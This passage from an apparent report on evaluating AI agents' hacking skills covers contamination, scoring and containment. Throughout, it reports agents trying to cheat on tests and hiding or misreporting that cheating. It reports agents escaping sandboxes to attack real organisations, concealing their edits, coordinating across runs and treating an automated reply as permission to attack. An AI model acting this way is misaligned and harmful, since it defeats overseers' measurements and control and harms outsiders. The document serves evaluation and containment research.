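Testers can write new tasks and keep them private, as AISI does for its narrow suite. This protects against agents looking up or remembering solutions for as long as the tasks stay secret. It is expensive because experts have to write the tasks, and outsiders can't check the tasks for faults or repeat the test. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. Secrecy doesn't prevent leaks inside the test environment. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file.

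#### Fresh competitions

CTFusion enters agents in live competitions whose puzzles don't have public solutions yet. Several agents share one team account, but software between them and the competition keeps a separate record of each agent's progress. The software forwards only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so the agents appear as a single team on the scoreboard and can't see what the others have solved.

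Lee and colleagues tested three models with two agent frameworks in five competitions in 2025. The average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, and the three models ranked in the same order on both. The lower score in live contests fits the idea that leaked solutions inflate scores on the older benchmark. However, the competition website's ratings give only a rough comparison of difficulty, and Lee and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of harder puzzles from that of leaks.

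Live contests also end, so the researchers couldn't repeat runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. A model released a year later has to be tested on different puzzles because players have published solutions to the old ones. The study used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its success rates are weak evidence of what current models would achieve.

#### Rewritten tasks

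In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) reuse old puzzles by rewriting the code while keeping the flaw. Their software turns one Python puzzle into 24 versions, including the original. Some versions have new names for everything in the code. Others contain loops and functions that never run, misleading comments, or a combination of these. Half have also gone through a tool that encrypts text and compresses the program. The same attack works on every version.

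The researchers made families from 16 puzzles and ran 13 configurations of nine models on each version five times.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| New names and all the additions | 55.7% |
| Encrypted and compressed, with or without other changes | 23% to 29% |

The original score is high because Honarvar and colleagues chose puzzles that good models could already solve. New names had a tiny effect, which is evidence that the models did not depend on recognising familiar code. Scores dropped a lot on the encrypted versions, which also suggests that the models hadn't simply memorised the flags. The rewriting doesn't change what a program does, so a memorised flag should still have worked.

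The larger drops may be partly due to the token limit, so they don't show that the models failed to understand the flaws. Agents reached their limit of 200,000 tokens in 97.9% of all failures, and some might have succeeded with more. They also made almost twice as many tool calls on the versions with all the additions as on the originals. The harder versions therefore test persistence and code-cleaning as well as the original skill, and the mild changes are better for a tester who only wants to detect memorised code.

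Rewriting existing puzzles is cheaper than commissioning new ones, but it requires a working reference solution to confirm that each version is still solvable. Honarvar and colleagues had to drop several puzzles because the solution was faulty or missing, or because the code contained deliberate errors that their software couldn't process. The software currently handles only Python.

### How agents got 1,056 flags

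In an August 2026 study of how agents solve CTFs, Milner and colleagues ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four public collections. The agents recovered 1,056 flags in about 1,400 attempts.

For each attempt, software found where the flag first appeared. A judge model then looked for an earlier step in which the agent had actually exploited the target. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every attempt separately, in case one favoured agents from its own developer. Human experts reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in an agent's reasoning. The table shows the Claude judge's results.

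| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| By carrying out an attack | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Flags in the second row should usually count. An agent that breaks a simple cipher in its written reasoning has solved the puzzle, even if it never ran a program. By that standard, about 84% of the solves were valid.

Most of the remaining flags were easy to find in the test environment. Milner and colleagues attribute 151 to this exposure and only 17 to memory or outside lookup, so on these benchmarks, removing exposed flags would correct more scores than preventing recall. But the method only detects memory when an agent uses it instead of carrying out the attack. An agent that remembers a published solution and follows it step by step looks the same as one that worked out the solution itself, so 17 is a minimum.

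The share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6% on a collection called CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. This share depends on the models, the scaffold and how the testers set up the environment, so cutting other developers' Cybench scores by 31% would not reliably correct them. In the copied-solution example, which came from Cybench, the agent couldn't reach its target.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The models' order also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new scores (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship). This rule penalises agents for correct reasoning, so it overcorrects the scores. With only six models, small score changes can also change the ranking.

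Security researchers checked the judge by assessing 92 attempts without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its findings that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of its findings that none had. If those rates held for all attempts, about 50 of the 770 supposed attacks and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would be doubtful. The true share of unsupported flags could therefore be somewhat higher than 16.2%.

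### How often agents try to cheat

AISI's July 2026 study counted cheating attempts, whether or not they worked. None of the agents had been prompted to cheat. A language model monitor read each trajectory and labelled both the whole run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand.

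The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Common methods of cheating included searching for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI thinks a developer's training methods substantially influence this behaviour.

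These rates are lower bounds on how often agents tried to cheat, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They don't measure how many successes were false. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, but an attempt may achieve nothing, and the agent may then solve the task honestly or fail. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, although it can't rule out a trick that both the monitor and the human reviewers missed.

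Successful cheating seems to be much rarer than attempted cheating. Hamin and Edelman found that cheating had produced the solution in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 4.8% of the logs from its internal CVE-Bench. These figures come from older models and different tasks, so dividing them by AISI's rates wouldn't give the chance that an attempt succeeds. The CVE-Bench figure is higher mainly because particular tasks had loopholes, which several models found independently.

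Asking the model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a real misunderstanding.

A reviewer has to check the commands a model ran, because reading its written reasoning is not enough either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it writes its reasoning out. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

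### Scoring a run that cheated

Testers who detect cheating still have to decide what to do with the run, and their choice can determine the result. METR faced this choice when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
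|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The agent would have failed without cheating |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Cheated attempts would have gone like the others |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | – | The agent would have succeeded without cheating |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, cheats successfully five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards the cheated attempts. Such differences on long tasks can change the horizon a great deal, because those tasks largely determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%.

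METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives agents no reason to cheat. But this can understate ability, because an agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly. The rule is therefore less cautious than it looks when testing whether a model is dangerous. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, although finding a loophole may itself take considerable skill.

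Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids bias only if agents cheat equally often on tasks they could and couldn't have solved without it. If an agent cheats mainly when it gets stuck, discarding those attempts removes many of its likely failures. When METR discarded them, it also had no data left for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year.

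Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours, by contrast, would be almost seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That may well be right, but METR could not establish it with its own time-horizon test.

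The best solution is to close the loophole, make the rule explicit and run the task again. That takes money and time, and the agent may find another loophole. When testers can't repeat the runs, they can at least give the results under all three scoring rules. The choice of scoring rule hardly matters if one run in 500 involves cheating. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs if they are rare, and otherwise having a model automatically mark rule violations as failures.

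### Reviewing trajectories at scale

People can't read every trajectory from a large evaluation, and a small sample easily misses rare behaviour. If 1% of an agent's successes are false, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 60% chance of seeing none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to read about 300.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models review each transcript. The models receive the run's score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

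CAISI began with model reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, because people could remove false alarms but couldn't correct cases they never saw. CAISI used cases where the models disagreed to help find unclear rules. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on CTFs, where an ordinary solve can look like a shortcut.

Simpler methods work for some problems. In a review of 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 CTF tasks, AISI first read a sample of failed runs, then checked the length of the transcripts and how often agents used each tool. One model had used the tool for submitting flags 60,000 times in 710 runs, mostly to submit refusals, and in at least 30% of its runs it never engaged with the task. A search for a standard apology also found many of the refusals.

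Keyword searches are much worse at finding invalid solves than at finding refusals. Milner and colleagues tried one that looked at the command that first produced the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported solves and 28.2% of those backed by an attack, so it barely distinguished between them. Refusals often contain the same phrase, but a command that prints a file may be the last step of a successful attack or a lucky find. To tell which, the reviewer has to know what the agent did before it ran that command.

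AISI's language-model scans had a similar weakness, since they covered only some of the trajectories and processed messages one at a time. AISI also acknowledged that, without a sampling plan, it could not use its manual review to estimate how common each problem was. A better plan would be to have models review every success and people read all the flagged cases, plus random samples of the unflagged successes and the failures. The random samples would show how much the models had missed, including faulty tasks that had made agents fail.

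Benchmark designers can help by distributing machine-readable reference solutions. But agents can copy published solutions, and models can learn them in training, so CAISI suggests that designers consider sharing them only on request.

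## Keeping the test inside its boundaries

An agent that cheats inside a closed environment spoils the measurement. If it can also reach the internet, it may attack people who never agreed to take part. Agents did this several times in the summer of 2026, in tests by OpenAI and AISI and in environments that outside testers ran for the developers.

Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent's actions inside the test environment. A sandbox is one such measure. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, which discusses a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari, adds disposable credentials, control of outgoing traffic, live supervision, tamper-resistant logs, and a person who can stop the run.

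### The layers of containment

The table shows how a tester could contain the invented parcel company test.

| Layer | In the parcel company test | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Both containers run inside a virtual machine that holds nothing else | An agent that escapes its container and finds other data |
| Network limits | The agent can connect only to the web server and the database machine | Attacks on outsiders |
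| Separate credentials | Every password and key exists only for this test | A stolen password that works elsewhere |
| Live monitoring | Software checks commands and traffic during the run | Out-of-scope actions that nobody notices until later |
| A way to stop | One command ends every run and disconnects the machines | An agent that keeps going after an alarm |
| Human responsibility | A named person approves the set-up and answers alarms | An alarm that everyone leaves to someone else |

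With several layers of containment, one mistake may not be enough to let an agent out. But the layers can also interfere with each other. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI reduced its models' possible routes to the internet after the July incident, but kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack its own training environments, and they found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every one of these services. Logging helps people supervise an agent, but sending logs to another system requires a connection that the agent may be able to misuse.

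Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the same exercise revealed ways out of the virtual machines and a hidden way for agents to communicate. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and now monitors for attempts to collaborate. Testers can also directly measure an agent's ability to escape. AISI does this with SandboxEscapeBench, which places one sandbox inside another so that an agent can try to break out safely.

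A sandbox can leak information even if the agent never leaves it. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. It also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI warns that an agent that knows this may not behave as it would in ordinary use, so the leak can also make the evaluation less accurate.

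### Why testers open the boundary

If an agent fails in a closed environment because it lacks a common program that anyone could download, the test understates what a real attacker with internet access could do with that agent. OpenAI explains that AISI left internet access on in July so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

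Giving an agent internet access and turning off its filters both make a test more informative, but they also make a failure more harmful. Internet access lets the agent attack outsiders, and the filters might have blocked such an attack. Testers don't always need both at once. They can still measure most attack skills by running an agent without filters on a closed network, and they can use a simulated internet to see what the agent would do with access.

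Complete isolation is expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubted the extra security would be worth the cost. A small cyber range is easier to isolate than a data centre, but the model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the scaffold needs a connection to those servers. Testers can keep the agent's commands away from that connection by running them on a separate machine from the scaffold.

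Diario TI favours adding realism in stages. Testers would begin with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval. This seems sensible, although an agent that behaves well in the early stages may have recognised them as tests.

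### The incidents of 2026

| Test | Scale | State of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal cyber test | Thousands of automated actions, ending inside Hugging Face's systems | Agents broke through it |
| Anthropic's tests in third-party environments | Three organisations reached, in a review of more than 141,000 runs | Misconfigured |
| Irregular's CTF-style tests | A few interactions, including an attack on a real website | Misconfigured |
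| AISI's comparison of two ranges | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Internet access allowed on purpose, with unclear rules |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the models without their usual guardrails because it expected the sandbox to contain them. In July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in software connected to the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the database they entered contained the answers to the test. Hugging Face said it found no changes to its public models or datasets.

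Unlike most other tests, cyber tests measure the same skill an agent needs to escape the sandbox. Anyone testing whether a model can find zero-days should expect it to be able to find one in the sandbox itself. OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails on the assumption that the boundary would hold, so they weren't there to limit the damage when it failed.

#### Anthropic and Irregular

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three instances in which models had reached the internet from third-party environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments, which meant the models didn't have to defeat a working boundary. It paused those evaluations and began adding safeguards.

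Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that figure includes runs in properly closed environments, where the models had no opportunity to attack an outsider. An estimate of how often a model will attack when it can should count only the runs with an open connection.

Irregular had a similar problem. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some environments had internet access by mistake and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. Such mistakes can last a long time because testers who believe a network is closed have little reason to check for outgoing traffic. The obvious precaution is to try to reach an outside address from the environment before every batch of runs. This would catch a connection left open, but probably not an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used.

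#### AISI

AISI's sandbox worked as designed, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems. But the agents used the internet access they had been given to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, one tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by using fake identities to pressure a maintainer.

According to AISI, the activity began on July 25, and nobody noticed until the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymising network. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Monitoring designed for the evaluation might have caught the activity days earlier.

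The 19 actions came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs weren't independent, which makes these percentages less reliable as rates. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. Contact between runs is also a problem for capability scores, because an agent that inherits another's work hasn't made a fresh attempt.

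AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases that depended on people being careful. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that it had accepted the risks of open internet access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its other evaluations already had detailed network controls.

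Agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts that made the task seem unsolvable can't be the whole explanation.

### What can an agent be blamed for?

In Irregular's tests, the prompt told the models they had no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic flaw in a real website, and that OpenAI says the model believed the site was part of the simulation.

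If OpenAI is right, the test is mostly to blame. Suppose the parcel company's tester writes that every system within reach is simulated, then leaves the network open by mistake. The agent searches for the company's website, finds a real delivery firm with a similar name and breaks in through its upload page. The agent has harmed a real firm by doing roughly what the tester asked, relying on the tester's false information.

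Two questions help in judging such cases: whether the action would have been allowed if the prompt had been true, and whether the agent had good evidence that the prompt was false. An agent that finds current news, working payment pages and replies from strangers has reason to doubt that it is in a closed simulation. If it keeps attacking, the model's behaviour is at fault as well as the test. An agent that attacks something outside the simulated task has also broken the rules, even if no real person is involved.

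AISI's case is harder to judge because its technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That looks like concealment, but an agent playing an attacker in what it took to be a simulation might do the same. The instructions are also partly responsible, because they didn't specifically forbid deceiving people. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training (training to behave as people intend) wouldn't need to be told.

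It is also hard to verify what a model believed. OpenAI has an interest in how people see its model, and the studies of cheating found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what matters. But testers don't have to settle the question to contain an agent. Telling an agent that everything is simulated is a poor precaution, because it removes a reason for restraint that would matter if the boundary failed. A list of permitted addresses is better, because an agent that follows it will leave the real delivery firm alone whether or not it thinks the firm exists.

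### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity after a first phase of work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

AISI made the three changes it had promised in August. It tightened controls on internet access, so staff now have to justify access instead of granting it by default. It introduced monitoring meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It also reassessed how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

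The Zero Energy tests are an example of stricter testing. They ran offline, so the router mistake didn't open a route to outsiders. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test.

These controls make the test less realistic. An offline agent can't download a missing tool or look up the manual for an unfamiliar product. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, and some of that work might have been unnecessary with internet access. The time and cost of their attacks may therefore overestimate what a real attacker would need. Internet access couldn't have raised their success rate, because they succeeded every time, but it could make a larger difference on a range where agents often fail. Testers could measure this effect by running the same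 agents with and without a fixed set of approved downloads.

Blocking actions during a run also limits what the tester can learn. If the monitor stops an agent from sending a message to an outsider, the tester learns that the agent tried but not what it would have done after a reply. Losing that information is the right choice when it protects a real outsider.

Since resuming frontier training on October 1, OpenAI has given its models an offline collection of saved and indexed web pages instead of live internet access. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Saved pages work well for looking up documentation, and they let testers leave out published solutions. They are less useful for studying how an agent treats people, because nobody is there to answer its messages or reject its code.

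### Turning the incident into a test

AISI later used simulations to let agents attempt the kind of attack it had seen in July without exposing anyone to harm. The targets were simulated open-source projects and their developers, and the models ran without their cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on.

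| Model | Runs with a completed, unsanctioned attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The first two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 43%. Two models with the same true attack rate would show a gap as large as the one between Astra and Sol in only about one in a hundred comparisons. They would show a gap as large as the one between Sol and GPT-5.5 about a quarter of the time, so that gap is weak evidence that Sol and GPT-5.5 differ.

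Astra's 29.2% is much higher than the 12% (60 of 499 runs) in the AISI results that OpenAI published with the model. The two figures must come from different runs, because the 29.2% counts only completed attacks of one type and would otherwise be no higher than the 12%, which counts all attacks on out-of-scope targets. The rate evidently depends heavily on the scenario, so neither figure measures how often Astra breaks rules in general.

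In the earlier results, clearer instructions reduced attacks to 2 in 500 runs. In the later test, AISI rewrote the prompt to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. Stating the scope explicitly is therefore worth doing, but it can't replace network limits.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was a good sign, and the reply was a poor answer to a request to attack someone, but a vague message isn't authorisation. For permission requests to work as a safeguard, a tester needs to have a person answer them or set up an automatic refusal.

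OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across the company's own alignment evaluations. Both findings could be true, because a model can follow rules better in most situations and still be more likely to carry out one kind of attack, especially if it is better at completing what it attempts. AISI's figures for completed attacks partly measure skill, so counting attempted attacks would be a better way to compare the models' tendencies.

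AISI again considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. From the transcripts and the earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

A test based on a past incident can show whether a new model repeats a known kind of failure. AISI thinks it can expand this method substantially, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open technical problem.

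## Reporting results so that they can be compared

Suppose two labs test different agents on the same benchmark of 50 hacking tasks. Lab A reports a score of 40% and Lab B reports 60%. If the labs ran the benchmark differently, we can't conclude from these scores alone that Lab B's agent is better.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 50 | The 40 that ran on its machines |
| Attempts | One per task | Three per task, and any success counts |
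| Budget | 2 million tokens per attempt | 20 million tokens per attempt |
| Tools | Command shell | Shell, debugger and network scanner |
| Hints | A description of each flaw | None |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Model version | Public release | Early test version |
| Scoring rule | Flag, plus a check that the agent used the intended flaw | Flag only |

Lab A's agent solved 20 of 50 tasks (40%). Lab B left out ten of those tasks, and its agent solved 24 of the remaining 40 (60%). If Lab A's agent failed all ten of the tasks that Lab B left out, it would score 50% on Lab B's list, which would halve the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

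The extra attempts could matter even more. If Lab B's agent had a 26% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would still solve about 60% of them within three attempts, so its score for a single attempt could be well below Lab A's 40%. Lab B also allowed up to 60 million tokens per task over the three attempts, compared with Lab A's 2 million, and its tools may have contributed to its score.

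The hints favour Lab A because its agent didn't have to find the flaws. However, some of Lab A's failures may be refusals caused by its safeguards, which favours Lab B. Lab B tested an early model, which may differ from the one its customers eventually get. Lab A also rejected solves that used a flaw other than the intended one. On ExploitGym, a similar rule cut Claude Mythos Preview's total from 226 to 157.

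Nobody can correct for all these differences by calculation, because they interact. For example, a debugger is of little use to an agent that runs out of tokens before it can finish a debugging session. The labs have to rerun the agents under shared conditions or publish enough detail for someone else to do it.

Real scores differ in the same way. On Cybench, o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks in the original study by Zhang and colleagues, but Princeton University's leaderboard for the benchmark listed it at 20% in July 2025. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 7.5% in the study to zero on the leaderboard. These are differences of three or four tasks out of 40, and both leaderboard scores come from single runs, so luck could explain them as easily as the set-up.

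### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent solves a task in 10% of attempts, its pass@3 is 27% and its pass@30 is about 96%. Reporting only pass@30 hides the fact that most attempts fail.

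Testers calculate a benchmark's pass@k by averaging the pass@k of each task. They can't work it out from the average pass@1. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, its pass@30 is 96%. If it has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average pass@1 is still 10%, but its pass@30 is 50%.

Testers who have made n attempts at a task and seen c successes can estimate pass@k by calculating how often a random choice of k of those attempts would include a success:

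pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The formula needs at least k attempts, so a tester can't calculate pass@30 from ten attempts without further assumptions. An agent with a 10% success rate on a task would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and the tester would then record a zero for a task the agent would very probably solve if given 30 attempts.

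The right measure depends on who is using the agent. Pass@k with a high k suits an attacker who can keep trying, while pass@1 suits one who gets a single try. A defender may care most about whether every attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of completing 30 jobs without a failure. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to choose the measure that fits what they want to know and to document it.

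### How much could be luck

On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and a newer version finished 6 of 10. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small counts:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31% to 83%.

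Fisher's exact test is a more direct way to check whether the two versions differ. If the version made no difference and chance alone decided which nine of the 20 runs succeeded, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The test tends to give p-values that are too high with so few runs, but even the less conservative estimate of about a quarter makes the result weak evidence that the newer version is better.

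A tester who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60% would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model. At AISI's figure of about $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.6, 45 runs would cost about $3,800 per model. That is a lot for many university groups, though not for a government institute or a large developer.

Larger differences can be detected with fewer runs. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in 6 and 7. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.06 for 1 versus 6 and p ≈ 0.02 for 1 versus 7.

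Readers often compare intervals by eye instead. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. The interval for 83 runs from 74% to 89%, so the second model may be no better. The warning is sensible, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is large enough to detect. Kimi K3's interval for 1 of 10 is about 2% to 40%, and the interval for 7 of 10 is about 40% to 89%. These overlap very slightly, yet Fisher's test gives fairly good evidence of a difference.

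### Repeated runs and different tasks

Repeating a task shows how much an agent's results vary from run to run. Some variation remains even when testers set the model to choose its most likely output every time because, as NAAIMES points out, how a provider groups requests can affect the results. But no number of repeats shows how the agent would do on a different task. A hundred runs of The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that task but provide very little evidence of how the agent would do on another company's network.

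Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can make a result look much more precise than it is. Suppose an agent attempts 70 tasks five times each, always solving 35 of them and never solving the others. Counting all 350 attempts as independent gives a success rate of 50% with a margin of error of about five percentage points. But the repeats added no information, because each task had the same result every time. Treating the 70 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks gives a margin of about 12 points. If the only question is how the agent does on these exact tasks, the score is 50% with no visible uncertainty. A report therefore has to state which kinds of variation its margin of error covers.

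Comparisons between two agents are more precise when both attempt the same tasks and testers compare their scores task by task, because the effect of hard tasks on both scores then largely cancels out. Kassianik and colleagues used this approach to compare DeepSeek V4 Flash's results on log investigations under two spending limits, one twice the other. The model scored 0.9 points higher with the larger limit. They repeatedly drew random samples from the list of questions and recalculated the difference each time, which gave an interval from −4.9 to +6.9 points. The larger limit may therefore have done nothing or helped by several points.

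### Curves and matched budgets

Scores often rise with spending, so a single percentage gives only one point on the curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Results at the low end show what someone with little money could do, and those at the high end are closer to what a well-funded group could achieve.

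METR describe two ways to compare agents using such curves. Testers can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix a score and compare the spending needed to reach it. The second method still works when every agent gets full marks, as on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's. But this method gives no figure for an agent that never reaches the chosen score.

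Matching budgets also requires choosing a unit. Each hypothetical agent in this table succeeds half the time once it has used the amounts shown, and its success rate rises steadily as it uses more.

| Agent | Tokens | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 million | $20 | 5 hours |
| Birch | 40 million | $8 | 8 hours |
| Cedar | 30 million | $30 | 2 hours |

Ash performs best of the three when each has 10 million tokens, Birch when each has $8, and Cedar when each has two hours. None of these rankings follows from the others, since a model can be cheap because its developer charges little per token, and fast because its provider uses better hardware.

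Giving each model the same number of tokens suits a comparison of how well models use a given amount of text, although models split text into tokens differently. An equal spending limit is more relevant to a criminal with a fixed budget, and an equal time limit matters when defenders may notice the intrusion. Prices can change suddenly, but readers can recalculate the cost later if a report records tokens as well as dollars.

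Even token budgets may not be comparable, because evaluations count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues count all tokens the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but not those used by a judge model. They found that other evaluations limited output tokens, turns or hours, and they had to estimate equivalents for some of these limits.

### Scoring attack and defence by cost

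In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues applied spending limits to tests of both attack (Cybench) and defence (Boss of the SOC). They also recalculated the models' results as if each attempt had stopped when its cost reached 80 cents.

On Cybench, an 80-cent limit cut Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 solved most tasks cheaply. A test with that limit would therefore have made Opus 4.8 look much worse relative to GPT-5.5 than a test with a higher one. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score hardly changed, but it had already been run under a low limit, so its records don't show what it would have achieved with more money.

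The cost per solved task also depends on the spending limit. At the 80-cent limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash looks cheaper than GPT-5.5, which cost $1.16 per solved task in its full runs. At its own full limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost more per solved task than GPT-5.5.

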